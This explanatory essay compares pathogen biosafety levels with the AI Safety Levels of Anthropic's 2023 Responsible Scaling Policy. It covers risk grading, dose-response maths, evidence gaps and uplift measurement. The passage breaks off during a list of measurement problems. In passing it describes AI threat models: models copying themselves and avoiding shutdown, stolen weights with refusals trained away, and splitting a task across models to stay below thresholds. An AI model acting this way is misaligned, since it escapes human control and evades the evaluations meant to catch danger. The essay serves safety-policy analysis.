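# Can safety levels modelled on pathogen containment work for AI systems whose dangers are hard to measure?

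## What are biosafety levels, and what did AI developers borrow from them?

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features for work with microbes and toxins. There are four levels, from BSL-1, the least strict, to BSL-4, the strictest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, borrowed the idea for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk that took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sets out AI Safety Levels (ASL), which it described as "modeled loosely" after the US government's biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Both systems match precautions to danger, with light rules for anything harmless and very heavy ones for anything that could kill a great many people.

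That matching requires knowing how dangerous the material is. A microbiologist can usually look the organism up, but an AI developer has to test a new model for abilities that nobody set out to give it, using tests that are also new. It is an open question whether safety tiers can work when they are based on such evidence.

### The four biosafety levels

The American reference work is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health and that first appeared in 1984. CDC also has a short online lesson with example microbes for each level. Two other sources give more detail on the precautions. *Biosafety Levels* comes from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, and *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical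 Laboratories* (2021) comes from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as a harmless strain of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food or drink, surfaces that are easy to clean, coats and gloves as needed |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate risk that cause human disease, such as *Staphylococcus aureus* | Limited access, self-closing doors, eyewash stations, a ventilated cabinet for any procedure that may splash or create an aerosol |
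| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when someone inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all work with live agents, respirators as needed, two consecutive self-closing doors, air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic agents, frequently fatal and generally without a vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses | Gas-tight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, airlocks, a shower on the way out, decontamination of all waste |

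The levels are cumulative, so a BSL-3 laboratory does everything that a BSL-2 laboratory does and then more.

A biosafety level grades the work done with a microbe, while biologists grade the microbe itself on a separate scale of risk groups, also numbered from 1 to 4. Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* explains that the risk group covers the danger an agent poses to a healthy adult, and that researchers must also review their planned procedures before choosing a biosafety level. For example, HIV is a Risk Group 3 agent, but a project's risk assessment may correctly conclude that staff can handle it under BSL-2 conditions, according to ASPR's *Risk Groups*.

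### The AI Safety Levels of 2023

Anthropic designed its levels to address catastrophes, which it defined as large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. A catastrophe could result from customers or insiders using a model, or from someone merely possessing one. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. A thief could cheaply train away a stolen model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. So each level has one list of measures for deployment and another for what the company called containment, which at ASL-3 mostly means computer security.

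ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess, and it requires no safety measures.

The company placed its own Claude 2, and probably the other leading language models of the time, at ASL-2. These models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not much use to anyone who wanted to do harm. One of them might supply a fact about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to help in practice. The ASL-2 measures included publishing descriptions of each model's abilities and limits, training models to refuse harmful requests, and guarding against opportunistic thieves. These measures overlapped heavily with promises that several AI companies had made to the White House that July.

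A model can qualify as ASL-3 in either of two ways. The first is misuse, where access to the model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. The second is autonomy, for which Anthropic set a threshold of a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks that bear on whether a model could gather resources and copy itself when no human tries to stop it. A model that needed further work to reach that rate would also qualify, provided the work cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

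The ASL-3 safeguards come in two stages. Before training such a model, the company promised security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and a state would have to spend heavily to do so. Before releasing it, the company would have world-class experts attack the safeguards, probably for many dozens of hours per subject, and would go ahead only if they failed to extract serious help with a catastrophe. (The trade name for this kind of deliberate attack is red-teaming.)

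The company deliberately left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It offered some guesses, though it expected the final definition to bear little resemblance to them. AI might by then be the main threat to a country's security in some important field, such as cyberattacks, rather than one of several contributors. A model might be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely unless humans made a focused effort to stop it. Or the weights might greatly boost somebody else's malicious AI programme.

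Each of these descriptions is, or would become, a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. An evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it has reached a threshold. A low score may only mean that the model was tested poorly, so testers also have to work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with better prompts, tools, further training or more computation. For misuse, the quantity that matters is uplift, which is how much using the model raises a person's or group's chance of success. Anthropic sketched a way to measure this by taking people with roughly the expertise of real attackers, giving the model to only some of them, and comparing how the two groups do.

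A model's ASL can also go down, for example from ASL-3 to ASL-2, if defences against biological or cyber attack improve or if the dangerous information becomes widely available anyway. The first condition has a fair parallel in biosafety, where the lack of a vaccine or treatment partly defines BSL-4. The second is harder to defend, because it gives a developer some reason to welcome the spread of dangerous information from other sources. The company prevented the most obvious abuse by excluding rival AI models from the baseline, so that a developer could not use another's recklessness to justify its own.

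Biosafety has separate numbers for the microbe and for the work, but Anthropic initially used one label for both a model and its safeguards. In a footnote, it explained that "ASL-3" primarily means a set of safety measures, as "BSL-3" does, but that it would also be convenient to call a model ASL-3 when its abilities call for those measures. Since October 2024 the company has used the label only for safeguards. A single label makes it easy to assume that once a model has a grade, nobody needs to look at the particular use. The HIV example shows that this assumption is wrong for microbes. The 2023 policy did leave a little room to consider use, for instance by allowing that a small group of vetted cancer researchers might get access to biology abilities that the general public would not.

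### The if-then rule

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came up with the ASL system and explained the reasoning behind it at the UK government's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) argued that general progress in AI is predictable because it follows the amount of available computation, which was then growing about eightfold a year. He said it is much harder to predict when a model will acquire a specific skill, such as the ability to construct biological weapons. He compared this to a car industry in which each new car had some chance of having a dangerous ability that nobody had designed, such as supersonic speed.

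His answer had two parts. One was a rule with an if-then structure: if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, then the company will neither release it nor train a stronger one until particular safeguards are ready. The other was frequent testing, since the rule is useless to a developer who does not know that the "if" has come true. (Amodei's spoken version of the levels differed a little from the written one. He tied ASL-3 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and brought in autonomous systems only at ASL-4, although the policy already had its autonomy test at ASL-3.)

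Under its written policy, Anthropic would test models for the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation that training a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It would also test every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger before a model reached the next level. The intended buffer was a factor of six in effective compute.

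If the real danger begins at an effective compute of *D*, the tests trigger at *D*/6. A model that falls just short of the trigger can grow at most fourfold before its next test, which takes it to 4*D*/6, or two thirds of *D*. The next test therefore triggers before the model reaches *D*, and its effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 while the testers finish their work.

This is sound as long as the buffer really is six. Checking this requires knowing *D*, but Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. The factor of six was a design target, and the company could not measure whether it had met it.

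When a test triggered, the company would first check whether it already had the next level's containment measures. If so, it would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause training and investigate whether the result was a false alarm. If it was, the company would develop new tests and revise the policy. Otherwise, it would not resume training until it had defined the next level and had working safeguards for it. The policy also covered worse cases. If a model had already passed the next level during training, staff would lock down the weights at once and senior executives would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than its tests had indicated, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies. The drafters anticipated such late discoveries, but expected the buffer to make them rare and withdrawals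 from sale to be seldom necessary.

OpenAI adopted similar tiers in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which graded risks from low to critical. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework and a set of "Critical Capability Levels".

### Known pathogens and speculative tiers

The simplest objection to the analogy is that the people who drew up the biosafety levels could list specific pathogens in each tier, while the AI tiers had to be speculative. This objection came from an early critic who on the whole welcomed the policy.

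Anthropic acknowledged that the levels above its current models were for systems nobody had built, whereas the top biosafety levels include pathogens that exist today. It compared the work to building an aeroplane while flying it. When it announced the policy, Anthropic also contrasted the "relatively stable BSL system" with its own levels, which it said would need rapid revision. That forecast was right, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026.

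Both sides accept the fact but disagree about how much it matters. It matters at least when classifying something new. A virologist can compare an unfamiliar virus with the agents already listed at each biosafety level, but in 2023 nobody could make that kind of comparison for ASL-3 because, by the company's own account, the tier had no members.

An agent can be placed in the top biosafety tier partly because data about it are missing. According to ABSA International's summary, BSL-4 includes agents that are related to known deadly ones and whose risk of transmission is unknown. An AI developer could likewise default to the top tier for a model whose dangers it cannot assess. The parallel is limited, though, because the biological default still depends on the agent having a known dangerous relative.

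A reader who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories replied to the critic that biosafety levels felt like a good metaphor. The reader objected instead that the RSP was still just a set of voluntary commitments, and that it could undermine real risk management by letting policymakers look as if they had acted when they had not. The reader would have liked risk-management professionals to be involved. The remark about the metaphor is one person's impression, given without an argument, so it is weak evidence that the tiers are sound. Whether the tiers are sound is also a separate problem from whether the commitments are binding. Writing the 2023 policy into law word for word would have left its upper tiers just as speculative. Even with a perfect test for bioweapons uplift, the company could still have changed the rule that the test was meant to trigger, with the approval of its own board.

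Like the AI developers' policies, the BMBL is voluntary. CDC stresses that it intended the manual as advice rather than regulation, though it recognises that some people use it as regulation. A larger difference may be who writes the documents. More than 200 scientists and other professionals contributed to the manual's sixth edition. Amodei wrote several drafts of the RSP from scratch for the company he runs, with advice from ARC Evals, an outside group that specialises in testing models. He presented the result as a prototype, almost certainly imperfect, rather than a substitute for regulation, and hoped that governments would build testing and auditing regimes from the best parts of such policies.

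## How precisely are pathogens measured when they are assigned to a level?

Biologists assign most pathogens to a level on fairly rough evidence. They weigh several criteria, most of which they express in words such as "rarely" and "usually", and for many dangerous microbes nobody knows how many organisms it takes to infect a person. This imprecision matters less because there are only four levels, and knowing roughly how deadly a disease is will usually narrow the choice to one or two. Biologists also have evidence that requires no fine measurement, most obviously the records of people who have caught the disease.

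### The criteria and the risk-group lists

The BMBL, the American manual, separates its levels by four criteria: how infectious the agent is, how severe a disease it causes, how it spreads, and what the laboratory plans to do with it. For agents that cause moderate or severe disease, the level also depends on whether the agent already occurs in the area. Whether a vaccine or treatment exists also matters a lot, especially near the top of the scale. No formula combines these criteria, so the people assigning the levels have to use their judgement.

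Origin matters because a foreign microbe may meet a population with no immunity and doctors who do not recognise it. Counting origin also makes the grade depend partly on where the laboratory is. Under WHO's earlier system, according to Alfaisal University's *Classification of Infective Microorganisms by Risk Group*, each country was supposed to draw up its own risk groups after considering factors such as local immunity, the presence of insects or other carriers, and standards of hygiene. Two countries could therefore correctly put the same organism in different groups.

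American researchers usually start from the list in Appendix B of the NIH Guidelines, the rules for research with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. The list sorts agents into the four risk groups, and the University of Oregon's *Safety Considerations* reproduces the definitions. Risk Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Agents in Risk Groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, but prevention or treatment may be available for Risk Group 3 and usually is not for Risk Group 4.

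None of these definitions contains a number. The line between the top two groups also depends as much on the state of medicine as on the microbe, so a good new drug could in principle move a virus down a group even if the virus hadn't changed.

NIH acknowledges that its list is incomplete. Appendix B reflects "the current state of knowledge" and covers the more commonly encountered agents, according to Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*. It leaves out mutated and recombined strains, even though the rules it belongs to cover genetic alteration. A researcher who alters a listed organism has to start from the original's risk group and work out what the change has done. NIH (2013) warns that unlisted agents do not fall into Risk Group 1, the safest group, by default. It requires an assessment based on their known and potential properties and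 their relationship to listed agents.

In June 1995, NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA reviewed a new version of the list, and its members agreed that a risk group was initial guidance for choosing containment. The individual laboratory does the rest of the work of choosing it.

### The six-step assessment

The sixth edition of the BMBL has a six-step procedure for that work, which ABSA International describes as part of an ongoing process of risk management:

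1. Staff identify the hazards of the agent and make a first estimate of the risk. Stony Brook University, in its version of the procedure, includes routes of transmission, infectious dose, host range and genetic characteristics here.
2. They identify the hazards of the planned procedures, such as work with needles, animals or large volumes, or anything that creates an aerosol.
3. They choose a biosafety level and add any further precautions that the work calls for.
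4. Before starting, they go through the plan with a biosafety professional or another expert.
5. They check that the staff are proficient and that the safety equipment works.
6. They return to the assessment regularly and change it if necessary.

Only the first step is mainly about the pathogen. In the five-step version used by the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, staff assign an initial biosafety level from the hazard evaluation and settle the final one after looking at the procedures.

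For the first step, staff can consult the manual's summaries of individual agents. *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* describes these as only "the starting point" for a laboratory's own assessment. A summary cannot fully account for the size or concentration of a sample, or for a strain that has become more virulent or acquired drug resistance. The recommended level can also depend on the work being done. For the bacterium that causes whooping cough, the manual recommends BSL-2 for ordinary work but BSL-3 for large-scale production. CDC concedes in the foreword that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions. Where there are too few data to judge, the manual advises erring on the side of caution.

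All of this depends on the laboratory knowing which microbe it has, and quite often it does not. According to the manual, many laboratory infections with *Brucella*, a bacterium people normally catch from livestock, appear to result from mishandling and misidentification, and automated identification systems can get some dangerous bacteria wrong.

In a more alarming case in Iowa in 2024, nobody suspected that a patient had Lassa fever, a West African viral disease whose virus normally calls for BSL-4. Cornish (2025) reports in *BMBL 6th Edition Updates* that three institutions saw the patient and three more received specimens for testing before anyone made the diagnosis. Investigators traced 180 contacts, including 34 laboratory workers at six laboratories. They classified 23 of those workers as high-risk, largely because of the tasks they had done and the protective equipment they had worn,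 and kept them away from work for 21 days. Five contacts developed symptoms, but all of them tested negative.

The virus's grade was well established throughout, but it protected nobody until someone thought to test for the virus. Hospitals partly address this problem with standard precautions, which staff are supposed to apply to every patient and specimen, whether or not they suspect an infection.

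### Infectious dose

Infectious dose, the number of organisms it takes to infect someone, is the most quantitative of the criteria. It is one point on a curve relating dose to the probability of infection, not a fixed property like a boiling point.

The simplest model of that curve assumes that each organism acts independently and has the same small chance, *r*, of getting past the body's defences and starting an infection. The average number of organisms that succeed is then *r* multiplied by the dose. If the organisms are scattered at random through whatever the person swallowed or inhaled, the chance that none of them succeeds is exp(−*r* × dose). The chance of infection, *P*, is whatever remains:

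*P* = 1 − exp(−*r* × dose)

If an invented microbe has an *r* of 0.01, a single organism has about a 1% chance of infecting someone, ten organisms have nearly a 10% chance, and 300 have a 95% chance. The median infectious dose is the dose that infects half of the people who receive it. Setting *P* to one half gives a dose of ln 2 ÷ 0.01, or about 69 organisms. The risk does not jump at that dose, and no dose in this model is completely safe.

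Estimating *r* directly would require deliberately infecting people. Suppose researchers gave 69 organisms to each of ten volunteers and five became infected. That result would match the figure above, but with only ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the true infection rate would run from about 19% to 81%. Putting those rates into the formula gives a median infectious dose between about 29 and 230 organisms. The value of *r* will also differ between strains, between inhaling a microbe and swallowing it, and between people with strong and weak immunity.

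No ethics committee would let researchers deliberately infect people with a disease that is often fatal and has no treatment, so for the worst agents researchers rely on animal experiments and reconstructions of past outbreaks. The BMBL's estimate of the lethal dose of inhaled anthrax comes mainly from experiments on non-human primates and studies in contaminated wool mills. The upper end of the likely range is more than twenty times the lower end.

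A twentyfold uncertainty about the harmful dose makes little difference to the choice of a biosafety level. Inhaled anthrax kills at least 80% of untreated patients, and nobody would move the bacterium down to BSL-1 if the true dose turned out to be at the top of the range. The uncertainty matters much more for narrow practical questions, such as whether a particular small spill has put anyone in danger.

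### The search for evidence

The Biosafety Research Roadmap, a joint project of the World Organisation for Animal Health, WHO and the think tank Chatham House, is the most systematic attempt to find out how much biologists know about these things. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's methods and overall findings. A working group of 15 specialists chose nine high-priority pathogens and searched databases, official reports and the scientific literature for evidence on how each pathogen spreads, its infectious dose, infections that people had acquired in laboratories, escapes from containment, and methods of disinfection. The group found gaps in the evidence for all nine.

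| Pathogen | Examples of missing or weak evidence |
|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth disease virus | Transmission under experimental conditions; the reason for a three-day quarantine after work with it |
| *Shigella* (a cause of dysentery) | The best strengths and contact times for common disinfectants; laboratory infections are probably under-reported |
| Avian influenza virus (H5N1) | Infectious dose in humans; no known laboratory infections |
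| SARS-CoV-2 | Infectious dose; laboratory infections; protective equipment for rapid tests |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | Which class of safety cabinet to use |
| Anthrax bacterium | Infectious dose through the skin or gut |
| *Brucella melitensis* | Working strengths of many disinfectants |
| Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus | Infectious dose from a tick bite; safe handling of infected ticks |
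| Lassa virus | Infectious dose through the skin or gut; the part that carriers without symptoms play in its spread |

Infectious dose is at least partly unknown for five of the nine. Reference works also sometimes disagree about what is known. For anthrax through the skin, the BMBL gives an estimate, prefaced with "It is believed", while the Roadmap lists the dose as unknown.

The reviewers were just as critical of the evidence for the safeguards. Laboratories normally have their safety cabinets recertified every year, but there is little evidence that a year is the right interval. Many high-containment laboratories make staff shower on the way out, and it is unclear whether the shower is meant to remove pathogens or to remind people to change their clothes. Blacksell and colleagues call such practices biosafety "folklore". They argue that unnecessary precautions cost money that poorer laboratories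 do not have and can distract or demotivate staff, while unsound ones create a false sense of security. Their proposals include a global system for reporting laboratory infections and escapes, and a review of whether pathogen risk groups are useful.

The reviewers set out to find gaps, so it is unsurprising that they found some, and they did not try to estimate how often laboratories choose the wrong level. Filling most of the gaps would not change a pathogen's level. For example, not knowing the ideal strength of bleach for *Brucella* is a reason to test bleach rather than to reclassify the bacterium. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that biologists first measure a hazard precisely and then pick a safeguard of known strength to match, because they often have neither measurement.

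Three years later, the position was similar for two of the deadliest known viruses. Hendra virus reaches people from fruit bats by way of horses. Nipah virus also comes from fruit bats, and people have caught it from pigs, from palm sap that bats had contaminated, and from each other. Blacksell, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Hendra and Nipah viruses*, reviewed the evidence that a laboratory would need in order to assess the risks of working with them. (Stuart Blacksell led both this review and the Roadmap papers, so they are not independent assessments.)

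Scientists identified these two viruses in the 1990s but still don't know the infectious dose in humans for either. The reviewers say nobody can infer it directly from experiments that expose animals by aerosol or through the nose. They recommend assuming that even a low dose can infect people, including through the air, and applying conservative controls to every plausible route of infection.

Nipah's fatality rate and how easily it spreads between people also vary from one outbreak to the next. The virus killed about 40% of patients in Malaysia and considerably more in some outbreaks in Bangladesh and India. It rarely passed between people in Malaysia, but the strain in Bangladesh spreads readily in hospitals.

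Yet the appropriate level is in little doubt. Laboratories normally handle both live viruses at BSL-4, and a fatality rate of 40% justifies that about as well as one of 75%. The missing evidence causes more trouble in places such as an ordinary hospital laboratory that has to test a patient's blood. Staff there need to know whether a chemical or heat treatment has killed the virus, and Blacksell and colleagues found that many recommended procedures lack formal validation across the relevant sample types and working conditions.

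### Grading a new virus: SARS-CoV-2

In early 2020, biologists had to choose a containment level for the newly discovered virus SARS-CoV-2. Nobody had measured its infectious dose, and estimates of its fatality rate differed widely. WHO and CDC still issued laboratory guidance within weeks, advising BSL-2 precautions for routine diagnostic tests on patients' samples and BSL-3 for growing the virus in culture.

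WHO and CDC had two good reasons to recommend a higher level for culturing SARS-CoV-2 than for routine testing. Genetic sequencing had shown that the virus was closely related to the one that caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which laboratories already cultured at BSL-3. Culturing also produces far more virus than a swab contains, so it is more dangerous than routine testing whatever the infectious dose turns out to be. This is essentially the NIH method for unlisted agents, in which the assessor considers an agent's known and potential properties and compares it with its relatives. WHO and CDC would have had much less evidence to use if the virus had come from an unfamiliar family.

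Some of the missing measurements came later. The SARS-CoV-2 instalment of *The Biosafety Research Road Map* by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) describes a trial in which researchers deliberately infected healthy volunteers. A low dose of an early strain infected 53% of those who had no antibodies to the virus. The reviewers found no evidence on the infectious dose in humans for any later variant, so the best measurement available by then was of a strain that others had largely replaced.

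They also found only one report of a laboratory-acquired infection, in an assistant researcher at Academia Sinica in Taiwan who was working in a BSL-3 facility in December 2021. This doesn't prove that the early guidance was right. The true number of infections is probably higher, because during a pandemic it is hard to tell whether a technician caught the virus at work or elsewhere. There was also no comparison group of laboratories that cultured the virus at BSL-2, so we cannot tell from the record whether BSL-3 was necessary.

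### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

WHO published the first edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983 and the fourth in 2020. The earlier editions sorted agents into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. WHO came to think that this had led people to assume a Risk Group 3 agent always needed a BSL-3 room, which is not true of HIV, for instance. High-containment laboratories are costly to build and maintain, so a country that believes it needs one for every test will not be able to do many tests.

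The fourth edition therefore starts from the activity. Assessors rate the likelihood of an exposure or release as unlikely, possible or likely, and its consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. They use a grid to combine the two ratings into an overall risk, from very low to very high, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. Most work needs only a set of core requirements. Laboratories add heightened control measures where the assessment shows they are needed, and a small amount of work needs maximum containment. This still resembles a system of tiers, but the tier depends on the particular job and laboratory as well as the microbe.

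The new approach requires more evidence than a fixed level, which can serve as a rough default when much about a microbe is unknown. A laboratory that has to justify its own precautions for each activity needs to know how its microbe spreads, how much of it is dangerous and which treatments kill it. Blacksell and colleagues point out that WHO's framework depends critically on good evidence about the very things that remain unknown for Hendra and Nipah. The new approach also makes it harder to tell whether two laboratories with different precautions face different risks or merely have different assessors. *Biosafety Risk Assessment Methodology*, by a group led by Sandia National Laboratories, says that an assessment should ideally be "repeatable and comparable", which is difficult if each one depends on the assessor's own idea of what "possible" means.

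Lists avoid that problem but have a worse one with new hazards. *Catching bugs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines the Federal Select Agent Program, through which the US government regulates a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous. It argues that checklists have some general advantages but cannot capture the largest biological risks, which come from pathogens that researchers have enhanced in ways that might let them cause a pandemic. Case-by-case risk assessment could in principle cover these, and Canada has introduced measures of that kind. But *Catching bugs* also concludes from attempts to reform the American programme that very high uncertainty can make formal risk assessment difficult too. Neither method therefore works well for a hazard that is both new and poorly understood, though case-by-case assessment at least requires somebody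 to consider it.

### What biologists have despite the gaps

Biologists have the advantage of a physical specimen. A laboratory can freeze a sample, sequence its genome and send part of it to another laboratory, which can then repeat the same test on the same strain. The results may not hold for the whole species, as the variants of SARS-CoV-2 and the differences between outbreaks of Nipah show, but the laboratories can agree on what they tested.

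Biologists also have human cases, which show directly what a disease does to people, though sometimes there are very few. Hendra has had only seven recognised human cases, four of them fatal, so the 95% confidence interval for its fatality rate runs from about 18% to 90%. The true rate could be lower still if mild cases went unnoticed, as some did with Nipah. Even so, 18% is far higher than the roughly 1% for SARS-CoV-2, and the seven cases are enough to justify strict containment.

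Animal experiments can provide some of the data that human cases cannot. Ferrets infected with Nipah, for example, develop a disease much like the human one, which makes them useful for studying how it progresses. But measurements from one species are hard to apply to another. For SARS-CoV-2, the Roadmap notes that researchers may need several kinds of animal to reach a definite conclusion on a single question.

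Records of laboratory infections are closer to a test of the safeguards themselves. Cornish cites studies in which laboratory staff caught tuberculosis at three to nine times the rate of the general population, and hepatitis B at two to four times the rate. For one bacterium that causes meningitis, the annual rate was 20 per 100,000 among microbiologists aged 30 to 59, against 0.3 per 100,000 for that age group in general. (She describes this as a twentyfold difference, though the two rates are nearly 70 times apart.)

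These records often show that someone was infected without showing how. In about 80% of the laboratory infections reported before 1978, and in half of those in a 2005 study, nobody could identify the event that caused the infection. Often the only clue was that the person had worked with the microbe or near somebody who did, and unnoticed aerosols may explain many of the cases. More recent reports are clearer about exposures, if not about infections. In 2021, American clinical laboratories sent the Federal Select Agent Program 103 reports covering 551 exposures, and all but one of the reports involved work outside a safety cabinet or other primary containment. The causes included staff not following their training and poor communication with the doctors who had sent the samples, and better measurement of the microbes would not have fixed either problem.

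Finally, biologists pool what they know. Canada's public health agency publishes safety data sheets on individual pathogens, and ABSA International maintains a database of risk groups. The European Union has a legal list of agents that infect humans, classified by level of risk, which it amended in 2019 to account for new agents and changes in scientific knowledge. None of these lists is complete, but a researcher who doubts a pathogen's classification can look up how others have classified it and ask them why.

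## What would an equivalent measurement of a dangerous AI capability require?

Biologists grade pathogens on rough evidence, so it would be unfair to demand great precision from AI developers before letting them use tiers. But even a rough grade requires a clearly defined attribute, so that graders all assess the same thing. Graders also need a test that has been shown to track the real outcome, and an estimate of the test's likely error. Other laboratories must be able to repeat the result, and what they grade must not change in ways that affect the grade.

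Temperature meets all these conditions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that thermometer readings are comparable because physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, anchor the scale. AI safety scores usually have no such reference points. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users will come to about half as much harm.

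Pathogens fall well short of this standard, and AI models fall short of it in different places:

| Condition | Pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Defined attribute | Mostly words such as "rarely" and "usually", but doctors broadly agree on what counts as an infection or a death | Researchers and developers define terms such as "uplift" differently |
| Test that tracks the real outcome | Human cases are the outcome itself; animal experiments predict it imperfectly | Mostly written or simulated tasks, with few checks against what people can do in practice |
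| Known error | Often wide, and unknown for many infectious doses | Easy to calculate for repeated runs, but unknown where testers may have missed part of the model's ability |
| Results that others can repeat | Laboratories can share samples of one strain | Exact copies are possible, but the developer controls access, and a change of prompt can change the result |
| Constant object | A frozen sample stays the same while the species evolves | A given set of weights stays the same, but people add tools, instructions and further training |

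AI models are arguably better suited than pathogens to repeated testing, but their dangerous capabilities are much less clearly defined, and the tests for them are much worse at tracking the real outcome.

### The model, its user and its tools

The harm an AI model can do depends on who runs it, what tools the model can use and what else that person has access to. Biosafety also considers context, grading the work as well as the microbe, but Ebola virus can infect anyone who opens the vial, however unskilled, whereas a file of model weights harms nobody until someone runs it.

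For biological weapons, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe a chain of stages. The attacker has an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, turns the data into a live organism, cultures and tests the organism, and finally releases it. A language model may help with information and planning, but the attacker also needs specialist training, materials and a laboratory. Some estimates that they cite put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000 worldwide. (They also judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That judgement is now old, but the list of stages has not aged.)

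A test usually covers only part of the chain of steps leading to an attack. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of drawing up a workable plan and then a 5% chance of carrying it out, so the overall chance of success is 1%. If a model raises the first figure to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance becomes 2%. A test of planning alone would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but the chance of a successful attack would rise by only one point.

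Test results also depend on the setup around the model. Testers normally give the model a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and limit how much text it may produce. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) explains that the problem this limit causes depends on what the testers say they measured. If they say they measured the model's ability, a tight limit may have cut short an attempt that would have succeeded. If they say they measured one model with one scaffold and one text limit, the result is sound but may not apply to a customer who pays for more text.

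### Calculating uplift

Uplift is the usual way of putting the user into the measurement. It compares two probabilities for the same task and the same kind of person:

Uplift = *P*(success with the model) − *P*(success without it)

A hypothetical model might raise novices' chance of completing a dangerous task from 2% to 8%, and experts' chance from 60% to 62%. The uplift is six percentage points for novices and two for experts, so the model has no single uplift figure. The difference is larger in relative terms, since the novices' chance quadruples while the experts' rises by about a thirtieth. A rule that required stronger safeguards at five points of uplift would apply if the developer tested novices but not if it tested experts.

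An expert without the model is still more than seven times as likely to succeed as a novice with it, so novices are not necessarily the main danger. The model adds six successes for every 100 novices who try, and six for every 300 experts. Anyone estimating the expected harm therefore also needs to know how many novices and experts will try, and how much harm a success would do.

People use the word "uplift" in incompatible ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several of them. A paper from the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, is concerned with help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses the word similarly but doesn't define the method. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it has meant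 the improvement of one model version over another. Two organisations could therefore both report "low uplift" after measuring different things.

Keeping the comparison group free of AI is also difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so people who are supposed to have only the internet may get some AI help. If that help raised novices' chance of success without the model from 2% to 5%, while their chance with it stayed at 8%, the measured uplift would fall from six points to three, though the model would be no safer. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded rival AI models from its baseline, which is harder to do when the search engine includes one.

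Even with everything defined, measuring rare successes takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' rise from 2% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 200 people in each group. (The trial guidelines recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which takes about 345.) Detecting the experts' rise from 60% to 62% takes about 9,300 in each group, and the two groups together would include well over half of the 30,000 qualified people thought to exist. Researchers can learn more from a small trial by scoring separate stages of the work, as a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory did in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), but then they again have to infer performance on the whole chain from its parts.

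### Six problems with the 2023 policy

These difficulties concern one quantity, but *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the whole first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Its method, measurement modelling, comes from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they cannot observe. For example, they estimate a person's risk of reoffending from observable facts such as criminal history.

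Nobody can observe catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's policy relies on indicators that can be observed: a model's abilities, its results on particular tasks, the setting in which people use it and the findings of red-teamers. The policy combines these into an ASL, which is only a rank. ASL-3 indicates a higher risk than ASL-2, but not how much higher. Kasirzadeh asks whether the ranks reflect the real risk (validity) and whether different evaluators would give the same model the same rank (reliability). She finds six problems.

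Three of them concern the definition of a catastrophe:

- **Models in combination.** The policy assesses models one at a time. Several models could each fall below the threshold and still be dangerous together, for instance if an attacker gave parts of a task to different ones.
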